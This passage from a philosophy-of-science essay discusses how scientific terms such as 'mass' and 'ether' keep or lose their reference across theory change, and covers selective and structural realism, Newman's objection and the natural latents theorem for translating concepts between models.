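Rivat's remedy is to tie each term to the range in which its theory makes accurate predictions. A term refers to a thing only if one can specify that thing within the range, and the term's core description must also belong to the range. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who worked under Ernest Rutherford, reported that a few of the charged particles they fired at metal foil bounced back at large angles. In 1911 Rutherford inferred that each atom has a small, massive, charged nucleus. The energy of the particles limited how small a structure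 the experiment could reveal, so on Rivat's account Rutherford's term referred to a compact lump of charged matter and not to individual neutrons. Any suggestion that the nucleus was a point did not help determine what the term referred to.

Physicists can often estimate the range before a better theory arrives. Galileo's law is that bodies near the ground fall with a constant acceleration *g*. Someone who suspects that it fails at great heights can introduce an unknown height *z*₀, beyond which it should not be trusted, and write

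acceleration = *g*(1 + *a*₁(*z*/*z*₀) + *a*₂(*z*/*z*₀)² + …)

where *z* is the height of the body and the *a*'s are numbers that measurements will fix. In fact the acceleration falls by about 0.03 per cent for each kilometre of height. If *a*₁ is −1, a natural first guess at its size, *z*₀ comes out at about 3,200 kilometres. The height that matters is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, so the guess is within a factor of two, and it used no theory of what gravity is. For a stone that falls from a tower, the added terms are tiny whatever the next theory turns out to be. A description of falling bodies that keeps to small heights should therefore survive the change, and so should the reference of its terms.

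Galileo took heaviness to be a quality of the body itself, while Newton took gravity to be a relation between two bodies. Rivat argues that the two descriptions apply to different ranges and so do not strictly contradict each other. If we consider only bodies near the ground and leave out the Earth, we can plausibly treat Newton's force per unit of mass as a property of those bodies. Rivat grants that this leaves many details to fill in.

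Rivat is stricter about the ether, arguing that the term failed to refer because physicists described the ether's fine structure at scales their experiments could not reach, although they could speak reliably of light waves. The difference depends on what goes into the core description, which Rivat takes as given, so Papineau's puzzle about which assumptions count remains. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao makes the related proposal that a causal description can stay exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions.

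### Two candidates for "mass"

"Mass" is a harder case than "Neptune" because two quantities in Einstein's special relativity fit the old term about equally well. Rest mass, or proper mass, is the mass that an observer travelling with the body would measure. Relativistic mass is the rest mass multiplied by γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light.

Newtonians held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for all observers. If a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram passes an observer at 0.6 of the speed of light, then γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) = 1/√0.64 = 1.25, so its relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms. In special relativity, its momentum is γ × rest mass × velocity, which is 1.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.75 when velocity is given as a fraction of the speed of light.

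| | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| For an observer whom the body passes at 0.6*c* | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |
| For an observer travelling with the body | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Same for both observers? | Yes | No |
| Mass × velocity at 0.6*c* | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Equal to the momentum? | No | Yes |

Neither quantity has all the properties that Newtonians expected of mass. Other Newtonian methods of measuring mass give more answers at this speed. Twice the kinetic energy divided by the square of the speed is 1.39 kilograms. Force divided by acceleration is 1.25 kilograms if the force acts at right angles to the direction of motion, and 1.95 kilograms if it acts along it.

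At everyday speeds γ is so close to 1 that all these methods agree. A 1,000-kilogram car travelling at 30 metres per second has a relativistic mass five billionths of a gram greater than its rest mass. Nothing Newtonians did with the word "mass" could have favoured one quantity over the other.

The two Newtonian beliefs cannot both be true, but Hartry Field concluded in a 1973 paper that there is no fact about which one is false, and so no fact about whether Newton's word "mass" denoted rest mass or relativistic mass. In his view, it partially denoted each and fully denoted neither. Yang (2021) quotes Field's paper at length in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics…*.

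A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for all observers" is false, because each reading makes one half of it false. Each half alone is neither true nor false. Philip Kitcher has similarly argued that "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen, referred to something on some occasions and to nothing on others.

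Field's view undercuts Kuhn's claim that Newton's "mass" referred to one thing and Einstein's to another. Nothing has, or ever had, both of the properties that Newtonians ascribed to mass, so there is no separate Newtonian quantity for the word to have referred to. Yang also reports Alexander Bird's argument that if every one of Newton's laws helped to fix what "mass" referred to, a single false law would leave the word with no referent. The word then could not refer to something different from Einstein's mass.

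Lewis's rule handles this case badly. Dropping the belief about momentum leaves rest mass as the only candidate, and dropping the belief about observers leaves only relativistic mass. If we stay neutral and require only that mass satisfy one belief or the other, both candidates qualify. Under Lewis's rule, "mass" in Newton's physics then refers to nothing, although Newton used the word to say many true things about planets and pendulums. Partial denotation avoids that result.

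John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977. According to Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, they saw strong evidence that Newton's "mass" and the relativistic term "proper mass" denote the same quantity. Rivadulla agrees, and also holds that the notion of relativistic mass is superfluous and misled Kuhn, Feyerabend and Field.

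Physicists now mostly use "mass" to mean rest mass, the meaning Earman and Fine favor. Einstein wrote in a 1948 letter that relativistic mass has no clear definition, and he recommended using only rest mass. The physicist Lev Okun reported in 1990 that the leading physics journals did not use relativistic mass. A few teachers have defended relativistic mass for its simplicity.

The physicists have a good reason. Edwin Taylor and John Wheeler, whom Yang quotes, trace the factor γ to the measurement of time. Dividing the distance the body covers by the time on a clock travelling with it gives 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, and multiplying this by the rest mass of 1 kilogram gives the momentum. So rest mass can satisfy both Newtonian beliefs if "velocity" changes its meaning. Field's argument, like Lewis's method, fixes the meanings of the neighbouring words in order to interpret one word. Changing the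 meaning of "velocity" lets us keep the meaning of "mass", much as Kuhn would have expected of words that students learn together.

Newtonians also believed that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, which is not true of rest mass in general. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) takes rest mass to be what Newton's word "mass" referred to, and accepts that Newton was therefore wrong about additivity. Suppose two bodies approach each other, both with a rest mass of 1 kilogram and both moving at 0.6 of the speed of light. Their momenta cancel, and the rest mass of the pair is 2.5 kilograms, not 2. Their relativistic masses do add up, since each body's is 1.25 kilograms and the pair's is 2.5.

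So if one counts the old beliefs each concept preserves, with "velocity" in its ordinary sense, relativistic mass beats rest mass by two to one. Physicists chose rest mass anyway, because they now care more about quantities that are the same for every observer. They used the standards of the new theory to judge which old beliefs mattered most. That is a sensible way to choose a vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence of what Newton was referring to, because a twentieth-century decision about a word cannot settle how people used it in the seventeenth. Delhôtel, in *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, likewise argues that examining the concept of mass cannot settle whether the theories are incommensurable.

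Norton defends continuity without choosing between causal and descriptive accounts. He argues that small errors do not disturb reference if the possible referents are few and far apart. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because the number must be whole. Similarly, the masses that the two theories assign the Moon at low speeds differ by a barely measurable amount, and Norton sees no other close candidate for the word to refer to. But relativistic mass is a close candidate, and Field's argument needs only one. A defender of Norton could say that relativistic mass is the body's energy divided by *c*², so "energy" already names it. This is a good reason to stop calling it "mass", but nobody had that reason before 1905.

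Yang proposes a single referent that covers both candidates, the energy-momentum four-vector, which combines a body's energy with the three components of its momentum. For the body at 0.6 of the speed of light, in units where *c* is 1, the energy is 1.25 and the momentum 0.75. The square of the vector's length is 1.25² − 0.75² = 1, which gives the rest mass, while the energy component gives the relativistic mass. The four-vector relates the two masses neatly, but it is hard to believe that Newton's word "mass" referred to it. Two cannonballs of equal rest mass moving at different speeds have different four-vectors, but Newton would have said that they have the same mass.

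*From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) argues that in relativistic field theory, where fields are the basic objects, mass, including rest mass, is no longer a fundamental notion. On this view, energy-momentum replaces mass, and rest energy divided by *c*² counts as a generalised kind of mass because it plays a similar role.

Rivat's restriction makes the dispute less pressing. Newton's physics is accurate only at speeds far below that of light, so what Newtonians believed about observers moving at 0.6 times the speed of light plays no part in fixing what they referred to. No measurement they could make within that range would separate the two quantities. Anyone who extends the old word beyond the range has to choose between them, because its earlier use doesn't settle the question. Someone who valued "warmth" before learning that a fireplace and a chili pepper are hot in different ways is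 in the same position.

### Can a theory of reference settle what exists?

Philosophers have used theories of reference to argue about what exists, a practice Michael Bishop and Stephen Stich attacked in *The Flight to Reference* (1998). Such a philosopher starts with a theory of reference, for example that a term refers to whatever caused the effects it was meant to explain. The philosopher then shows that the motion of particles caused the effects "caloric" was meant to explain, infers that "caloric" refers, and concludes that caloric exists.

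Bishop and Stich object to the last step, which assumes that if "caloric" refers, then caloric exists. This principle is trivial for reference as people ordinarily understand it. But the philosopher has replaced reference with a particular causal relation, and words stand in many relations to things. Somebody has to show that this relation obeys the principle in the case of caloric, which requires already knowing whether caloric exists.

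The case of Vulcan supports them. The causal theory connects "Vulcan" with the curvature of space and time, but astronomers conclude that the causal theory is wrong, not that Vulcan exists. We use what we know about the planets to test a theory of reference, not the other way around.

Clear cases like these rule out some accounts, including the crude causal one, but accounts that agree on every clear case can still disagree about the disputed ones. Getting the clear cases right is therefore not enough to make a theory trustworthy on the unclear ones, whereas a thermometer checked against ice and boiling water can be trusted in between. Field, Earman and Fine could all accept that "Neptune" refers and "Vulcan" does not. They also agreed about what special relativity implies for fast-moving bodies, so no experiment could have decided between them. They disagreed about how to read Newton and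 which of his sentences to count as true, not about what there is in the world.

It is similarly hard to use a theory of reference to decide what someone should go on valuing. Suppose an admirer of Le Verrier had left money in 1860 for the study of Vulcan. On the crude causal account, the executors may spend it on research into curved space and time. On Lewis's account, there is nothing to study, and they should give the money back. Sensible executors would instead ask whether the donor had cared about Mercury's orbit or about finding new planets. If the bequest had been for the study of Neptune, they would not have needed to ask, even though the donor might well have wrongly believed that Neptune was 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

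## Structure: keeping the equations and the parts that did the work

Most of the philosophers who argued over what "mass" or "ether" referred to were really arguing about scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true and the things they describe exist. Putnam gave the best-known argument for it, that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied by listing twelve theories that worked well in their day but whose central terms, as far as we now know, refer to nothing. The list includes theories of the crystalline spheres in medieval astronomy, the humours in medicine, phlogiston, caloric, vital forces in physiology and the optical ether. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not.

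The ether is the most troublesome entry. Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration of the ether, and his theory implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Experimenters looked for the spot and found it. There is no ether, so passing such a test does not show that a theory's central terms refer. Many philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from the list, that present theories will probably turn out to be wrong in the same way. This argument is called the pessimistic induction.

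The stronger conclusion is shaky. Laudan did not pick his theories at random, and few people would consider the theory of humours comparable to modern physiology. Peter Lewis also found a statistical mistake in the reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which 20 are true, and that every true theory succeeds along with 5 per cent of the false ones. Most of the successful theories are then false (49 of 69), but success is still good evidence, because it raises a theory's chance of being true from 2 per cent to 29 per cent.

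Moti Mizrahi tried to improve on a hand-picked list by drawing 40 theories at random from a larger collection. He found that scientists still accept 72 per cent of them and have abandoned only 15 per cent. But Laudan asked whether accepted theories are true, and counting how many are accepted does not answer that.

But statistics do not explain how the ether theory could predict the bright spot. Realists have two main answers, each a rule about which parts of an old theory to keep believing.

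### Keeping the parts that produced the successes

Selective realists say that a theory's successes support only the assumptions that produced them. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed this rule in the 1990s. The bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow is an example. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the spot, so waves that spread from the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. This reasoning requires that light oscillates and that its oscillations add up, but not that the ether is made of molecules.

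Psillos counted an assumption as essential if scientists could not have derived the prediction without it and no reasonable substitute was available. Timothy Lyons objected that the lack of a substitute has no bearing on whether scientists actually used the assumption. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai have since proposed a cleaner test: realists should not believe an assumption if a weaker one that follows from it is enough to derive the prediction. "Molecules of ether vibrate" implies "something in light oscillates", and the second is enough to derive the bright spot, so realists should not believe the claim about molecules.

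Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that people judge which parts of a theory were responsible for its success only after the theory has fallen. Scientists who held the theory often judged wrongly. Maxwell ended his treatise on electricity and magnetism by insisting that energy passing between bodies must reside in a material medium. August Weismann argued in 1892 that the cells of a body could not differ unless each kind received a different portion of the hereditary material. Biologists now think that nearly every cell carries a full set of genes and that cells differ in which genes are active. If Maxwell and Weismann could not tell which parts of their theories were necessary, we have little reason to trust our judgement about ours.

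Stanford later added that the rule is bound to look good in hindsight. Realists use today's theory to decide both which old assumptions were true and which ones produced the successes, so the two lists naturally agree.

Psillos replies that scientists can identify what made a theory succeed without knowing which theory will replace it. The pull of the other planets turns Mercury's orbit by about 531 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers had traced this part of the motion to Newton's law of attraction well before Einstein explained the remaining 43 seconds, which Le Verrier had attributed to Vulcan. Einstein required his own theory to recover Newton's law.

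This reply works well where there is a calculation to inspect. Anyone in Fresnel's day could have gone through the derivation of the bright spot and noticed that no step involved molecules. Maxwell's remark was about what he could conceive, not about a step in a derivation. Weismann's case is harder. He could have made do with the weaker assumption that something about the hereditary material differs in its effect from cell to cell, but he saw no way for this to be so unless the material itself differed. The Vickers-Alai test works only for someone who can think of the weaker assumption. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Stanford later made this the main problem, arguing that scientists in every period have failed to think of other theories that fitted their evidence just as well.

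### Keeping the equations

The other rule, to keep the equations, is older. In the 1890s French intellectuals were declaring science bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing. Henri Poincaré answered them at a physics congress in Paris in 1900. He said that the equations survive when a theory falls because they express real relations between things. Physicists had once spoken of motion and now spoke of electric current, but he held that these were only names for objects that nature will always hide from us.

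John Worrall revived this view in 1989 under the name structural realism, using Poincaré's own example of Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light. The simplest of them concern light that strikes a pane of glass while vibrating parallel to its surface. Let *i* be the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. Let *n* be the refractive index of the glass, about 1.5. *R* and *T* are the amplitudes of the reflected and transmitted light as fractions of the incoming amplitude. Then

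1 + *R* = *T*

(1 − *R*) cos *i* = *nT* cos *r*

Together these give *R* = (cos *i* − *n* cos *r*)/(cos *i* + *n* cos *r*). For light arriving at 45 degrees, *r* is about 28 degrees and *R* is about −0.30, where the minus sign means the vibration reverses. The share of energy reflected is *R*², or about 9 per cent. Fresnel and Maxwell agree on both equations but have different reasons for them.

| | Fresnel | Maxwell |
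|---|---|---|
| What vibrates | Molecules of the ether | Electric and magnetic fields |
| Reason for the first equation | The ether does not slip where air meets glass | The electric field along the surface is the same on both sides |
| Reason for the second equation | No energy is lost, and the ether is *n*² times as dense in glass | The magnetic field along the surface is the same on both sides |
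| Light reflected at 45° | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The correspondence goes further than the final formula. In Maxwell's theory, the permittivity of glass, which measures its response to an electric field, is also *n*² times that of air. Permittivity takes the place that the ether's density had in Fresnel's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall's conclusion that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content".

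Physicists might have kept the equations merely because they were convenient. Stemeroff (2022) points out that surviving structure helps the realist only if the old and new theories both use it to represent the same reality. Fresnel's case meets this condition about as well as any could, because both theories apply the equations to the same beams of light and panes of glass.

### Limiting cases

Fresnel's equations passed into Maxwell's theory unchanged, which is unusual. More often the old equation is a limiting case of the new one, meaning that the two approach each other under certain conditions. Newton's momentum is *mv*, and Einstein's is *γmv*, where *m* is rest mass. At speeds far below that of light,

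*γmv* ≈ *mv*(1 + *v*²/2*c*²)

At 10 kilometres per second, a little less than the speed at which a spacecraft leaves for the Moon, *v*/*c* is about 0.0000334. Half the square of this is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so Newton's formula underestimates momentum by about 5.6 parts in ten billion. For a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft, the Newtonian momentum is 10 million kilogram-metres per second, and the error is about the momentum of a 5.6-gram pebble moving at 1 metre per second. At ten times the speed, the proportional error is a hundred times larger.

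Textbooks sometimes derive Newton's equation from special relativity by letting the speed of light go to infinity. Laudan points out that this is odd, because the speed of light is a fixed number in that theory. Letting the speed *v* become small gives the same result without contradicting the theory.

Laudan also argues that such calculations show less than realists suppose. One theory is a limiting case of another only if every quantity in the old theory also has a value in the new one. Fresnel's ether was supposed to be an elastic solid, which should carry compression waves as well as the sideways waves of light, and physicists struggled for decades to explain why nobody ever saw the compression waves. Relativity assigns no value to the ether's compressibility, even at low speeds. So only some of the old equations are limiting cases of equations in the new theory.

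### Equations that were not kept

Ludwig Boltzmann saw a weakness in Poincaré's kind of answer as early as 1901. If the failure of past theories is a reason to distrust atoms, it is also a reason to distrust equations, unless the equations survive when theories change.

Stanford's example of a theory whose structure barely survived is the law of ancestral heredity, which Francis Galton set out in 1897. Galton held that a child's hereditary material comes directly from every generation of its ancestors. A quarter comes from each parent, an eighth from the grandparents on each side, a sixteenth from the great-grandparents on each side, and so on, adding up to half from each side. In modern genetics, all of it comes through the two parents, half from each. Galton's fractions still give correct average predictions for some traits in a population that mates freely, but geneticists treat them as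 a by-product of inheritance and not as a description of how it works.

A structural realist can answer that the fractions did survive, as averages. Stanford replies that the realist is then claiming only that an old formula will reappear somewhere and in some way in later science. Nobody in 1897 could have used that claim to decide what to believe about heredity.

Mirror symmetry is a better test, since symmetry is as structural as anything in physics. Physicists long assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. Laudan lists this among the classical claims that later field theory did not retain, and experiments on radioactive decay showed in 1957 that it is false. It still holds for gravity and electromagnetism, so a structural realist can fairly say that the structure survives within a range, as Newton's momentum does at low speeds. But the structural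 realist then has to guess the range in advance, much as a selective realist has to guess which parts are essential.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell defended a version of the view that we know only the structure of the hidden world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued against him that, if this were so, we would know almost nothing about it.

Suppose a theory's only claim about three hidden things is that some relation orders them, so that the first bears it to the second and the third, and the second bears it to the third. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. For any three things, such as a teapot, Neptune and a sparrow, the pairs (teapot, Neptune), (teapot, sparrow) and (Neptune, sparrow) form a relation with this structure. So the theory implies only that there are at least three things.

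The objection applies to anyone who states a theory's structure by Lewis's method of replacing its new terms with variables. Treated this way, Fresnel's theory becomes the claim that some quantity obeys the two equations and, when squared, gives the brightness of the reflected light. But anyone can define such a quantity by taking the square root of the brightness. The claim is true whenever the predictions about brightness are true, so it adds nothing about what lies behind them. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that this holds generally, provided the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things.

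A structural realist can reply by replacing fewer of the theory's words with variables. "Extended" applies to tables as well as atoms, so the realist may keep it and thereby say more about the atoms. Demopoulos answers that the result still amounts to the theory's observable consequences plus a claim about how many things there are.

Another reply is to count only relations that make a causal difference. Chakravartty (2016), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, identifies structures with relations between causal properties, which dispose things to affect one another in particular ways. That rules out the teapot, since no causal relation orders it with Neptune and a sparrow. This reply is better, but anyone who accepts it believes in more than structure, because saying that something in light acts on glass already says a little about what light is.

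Newman's objection also causes trouble for selective realists. Vickers notices that the rule of always preferring the weaker assumption seems to lead to bare structure, since the bare structure of any assumption is weaker than the assumption itself and yields the same predictions. A selective realist who follows the rule that far is left with the claim that Newman showed to be nearly empty. Alai denies that the rule goes this far. In practice people stop where a weaker statement would no longer explain anything, but the rule itself does not specify that point.

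### Knowing only structure and there being only structure

James Ladyman asked in 1998 whether structural realism is about what we can know or about what there is. Poincaré's version, called epistemic structural realism, is about what we can know. It holds that there are real objects behind the equations, but we can discover only how they are related. Ladyman defended ontic structural realism, which in its original form holds that structures are all there is. Votsis (2012) calls this the "no objects view" in *How not to be a Realist*.

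The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates structure with public offices. The United States Constitution defines the President, the Vice-President and the Speaker of the House by their relations to one another, regardless of who holds office. On the epistemic view, electrons are like office-holders whom nobody will ever meet, while on the ontic view only the offices exist.

Ladyman thinks that the epistemic view does little to solve the problem of theory change, because it keeps the hidden objects and only declines to describe them. If there is no ether, it does not help to say that we never knew its nature. He holds instead that theories capture relations that describe what would happen under various conditions. Newton explained that the Moon always shows us the same face because of the Earth's tidal pull, and physicists still give that explanation although they have replaced his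 account of gravity.

Psillos and others object that the epistemic view relies on a clear boundary between structure and nature that does not exist, since saying what an electron is partly means saying how it behaves. A mathematical pattern can exist without anything in the world matching it, so the ontic view must explain what distinguishes the real patterns from the rest. Bas van Fraassen argues that this cannot be more structure.

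### Values that depend on an entity

An optician in 1850 who wanted lenses that waste little light could state that goal in Fresnel's equations. Maxwell's theory would not have changed that goal, because it depended only on quantities that appear in both theories, so the optician would have ground the same lens.

The physicist Oliver Lodge came to believe that the dead live on in bodies of ether. Anyone who cherished the ether for that reason lost everything they valued in it when physicists gave it up, although every equation for reflected light stayed true. Selective realists and structural realists would both have discarded the part that mattered to such a person. Selective realists drop assumptions that predictions don't need, and no prediction in optics needs the ether to be a home for the dead. Structural realists keep the relations between amplitudes and angles, which would be the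 same whether or not the ether was a home for the dead.

If an old equation survives only approximately, a goal stated in its terms will usually survive approximately too. But a tiny change in a quantity makes a tiny change in value only if the value varies smoothly with the quantity, an assumption that was also missing in the case of the tepid room. Suppose a treaty bans any spacecraft with a momentum above exactly 10 million kilogram-metres per second. The craft in the earlier calculation would be legal by Newton's formula and illegal by Einstein's.

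Newman's problem applies here too. Structure alone did not distinguish warm from cold in the tepid room, but the owner could tell them apart, having felt both. A person who wants to keep a value through a change of theory therefore needs some way to identify what they value other than by its place in a structure.

Keeping the structure is enough to preserve some values. A citizen who is loyal to the presidency can transfer that loyalty to each new president. But a friend of one president will not feel the same about the successor, even though the successor stands in the same relations to the Vice-President and the Speaker. A rule for keeping structure preserves the first kind of attachment. It preserves the second only if something besides structure identifies the same person, and on the ontic view nothing else could.

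## A mathematical condition for translating concepts between models

Two people can agree about what the thermometers in a room will read even if one thinks heat is a fluid, caloric, and the other thinks it is the motion of particles. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) assume this kind of agreement and work out when a concept in one person's model must have a counterpart in the other's. They have in mind scientists before and after a change of theory, people from different cultures, and AI systems.

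### The two conditions

Two people, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of results. Each explains why X₁ and X₂ are related using a hidden quantity, called a latent variable. Alice's is A and Bob's is B, and the two may have nothing obvious in common.

Mediation is the condition that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable. Once Alice knows A, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂. Redundancy is the condition that either observation alone reveals the variable. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

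Their theorem is that if A is a natural latent and B satisfies mediation, then A is a function of B, so anyone who knows the value of B can work out the value of A. They prove it with diagrams that also keep track of errors. When the conditions hold exactly and A takes separate values, as whole numbers do, a short argument is enough:

1. By redundancy, some function *f* computes A from X₁, and some function *g* computes A from X₂. So *f*(X₁) and *g*(X₂) are always equal. Bob must accept this too, because it concerns only the observations, and he assigns them the same probabilities as Alice does.
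2. Suppose B has the value *b*. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so *f*(X₁) and *g*(X₂) are independent as well.
3. Let *p* be the probability, given *b*, that *f*(X₁) has a particular value *a*. Since *g*(X₂) always equals *f*(X₁), it has the value *a* with probability *p* too. Because the two are independent, the probability that both have the value *a* is *p* × *p*. Because they are always equal, it is also *p*.
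4. So *p* = *p*², which means that *p* is 0 or 1. Given *b*, then, A is certain to have one particular value.

The argument uses nothing about B except that it mediates, so it also covers theories that nobody has thought of yet.

If Alice's variable A mediates, this guarantee also requires A to be redundant. Bob may use any variable that mediates, and X₁ itself is one, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ from hearing X₁ again. If A is to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ and, for the same reason, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The argument assumes that A mediates. As a reader pointed out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a constant is a function of everything, so without that assumption Alice could meet the guarantee with a variable that tells her nothing.

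De Blanc wanted a map from the states of a new model to those of an old one, and the theorem provides one for the states of A. If *h* is the function that computes A from B, and Alice assigns the value U(A) to each state, then U(*h*(B)) restates her values in Bob's terms. The theorem also rules out the swap of warm and cold that a purely structural match allowed, because Alice and Bob read the same thermometers. But it does not help with the tepid room, where thermometers that show only "warm" or "cold" may disagree. If they do, you cannot tell from either one alone which word applies, so redundancy fails.

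### Gases, coins and approximation

In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas in equilibrium in a closed container, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two small, distant parts of the gas. Measuring either part gives a very precise estimate of the temperature (redundancy). Given the temperature, the motions in one part reveal almost nothing about the motions in the other (mediation). So any later theory that makes the same predictions about the gas, and explains why its distant parts are correlated, should contain something that determines the temperature, whatever that theory takes heat to be. Wentworth and Lorell argue this informally and do not calculate the approximation error.

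They do calculate it for a coin. Carol treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result is nearly redundant, because it is almost always the same in both batches. Someone who sees only the later batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the earlier one, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The uncertainty is this small because 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the earlier majority is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 6 per cent.

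With errors included, the theorem implies that a mediator determines a redundant variable to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves it.

Neither variable is quite a natural latent. The majority does not mediate, since "mostly heads" could mean 510 heads or 990. The bias mediates, but one batch does not fully reveal it. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, an essay from July 2026, calculates that the other batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are, because doubling a sample halves the variance of the estimate.

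Even slight noise rules out an exact natural latent. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ copies it, except that one time in a hundred X₂ is a fresh toss. The two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, but if Alice sees only X₁ and Bob sees only X₂, they can no longer each compute an informative variable that is certain to match the other's. For two closely similar measurements with Gaussian noise, the larger of the two errors is at least about a fifth of a bit.

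A fifth of a bit matters a good deal for a yes-or-no concept, which carries at most one bit, but hardly matters for a concept that carries ten, such as a temperature with a thousand distinguishable values. A goal such as "keep the room warm" is therefore less secure than "keep the room close to 21 degrees".

The strict redundancy condition requires each observation to nearly determine the variable, which a continuously varying bias never does. A looser condition lets the variable contain some randomness of its own. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, August 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if a variable meets the looser condition, some function of the observations meets the strict one, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors soon cut the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. With a factor of 96,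 an error of 0.1 bits could become 9.6 bits, which is more information than many concepts carry.

### How well the theorem fits scientific change

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept will survive into a future theory. Alice can apply both conditions using only her present model, so this would partly answer Stanford's complaint that people can tell which parts of a theory were sound only after it has been abandoned.

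But the theorem assumes that the old and new theories make the same predictions, and scientists usually replace a theory because its successor predicts something different. Wentworth and Lorell therefore limit the claim to parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. Newton's theory was very nearly right about most planets and slightly wrong about Mercury, so it would help to have a version guaranteeing that theories with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same concepts.

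*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 essay from the same project, uses a noisy channel to show that no such guarantee holds in general. The input is a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the output is a copy of the input, but allows one chance in 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) that it is unrelated noise. Bob is almost sure that it is noise and allows the same chance that it is a copy. By a standard measure, their probabilities are only about 50 bits apart. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty, and each meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. In the 2025 discussion of *Natural Latents*, the two researchers conceded that the problem remains, although a variant called the Solomonoff version avoids it.

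One reader of the 2024 essay doubted that this is a defect, because a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain even if its result takes few bits to convey. That seems correct, but it doesn't help someone whose values depend on the old division.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. This is easy when X₁ and X₂ are the states of two ends of a gas container, but harder when they are the states of two distant places "at the same moment", because in special relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous.

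A single variable is also a poor model of a whole theory. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many latent variables, each tied to the observations it affects. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that if two models organise their information perfectly by condensation's standard, each concept in one, taken together with the broader concepts above it, matches its counterpart in the other. Natural latents are the special case with one shared variable.

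Looser matches are possible. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a particle that moves randomly up or down at each step. Suppose one modeller summarises its path by its position after 500 steps, then after 250 and 750, and so on, while another starts with 480, 230 and 760. No single position in one summary determines a position in the other, but Eisenstat expects that a few together nearly do. The second modeller would then need several variables to restate a goal about the particle's position after 500 steps, as happens when a concept splits.

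So the theorem shows that a person can safely attach a value to a concept if many separate observations reveal it and it explains why those observations go together. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find it. It doesn't cover anything else a person might value, which may be a great deal. For example, a friend's unspoken grief may show in only one remark, and so fall outside the theorem.

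### Restating a whole theory

Logicians have an older and stricter test, definitional equivalence, which compares entire theories, each made up of a vocabulary and axioms. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if one can add to each theory definitions of the other's terms, written in its own vocabulary, so that the two enlarged theories have exactly the same consequences (Weatherall 2018, *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*).

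For example, suppose one theory of whole numbers uses only the relation "divides" and another uses only the operation "highest common factor". The first theory can define the highest common factor of *a* and *b* as the common divisor that every other common divisor divides. The second can define "*a* divides *b*" as "the highest common factor of *a* and *b* is *a*", so 4 divides 12 because the highest common factor of 4 and 12 is 4. With suitable axioms, each theory can express whatever the other can, and a goal stated in one vocabulary can be restated exactly in the other. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) sets out a looser test that can also count theories as equivalent when they sort the world into different classes of object.

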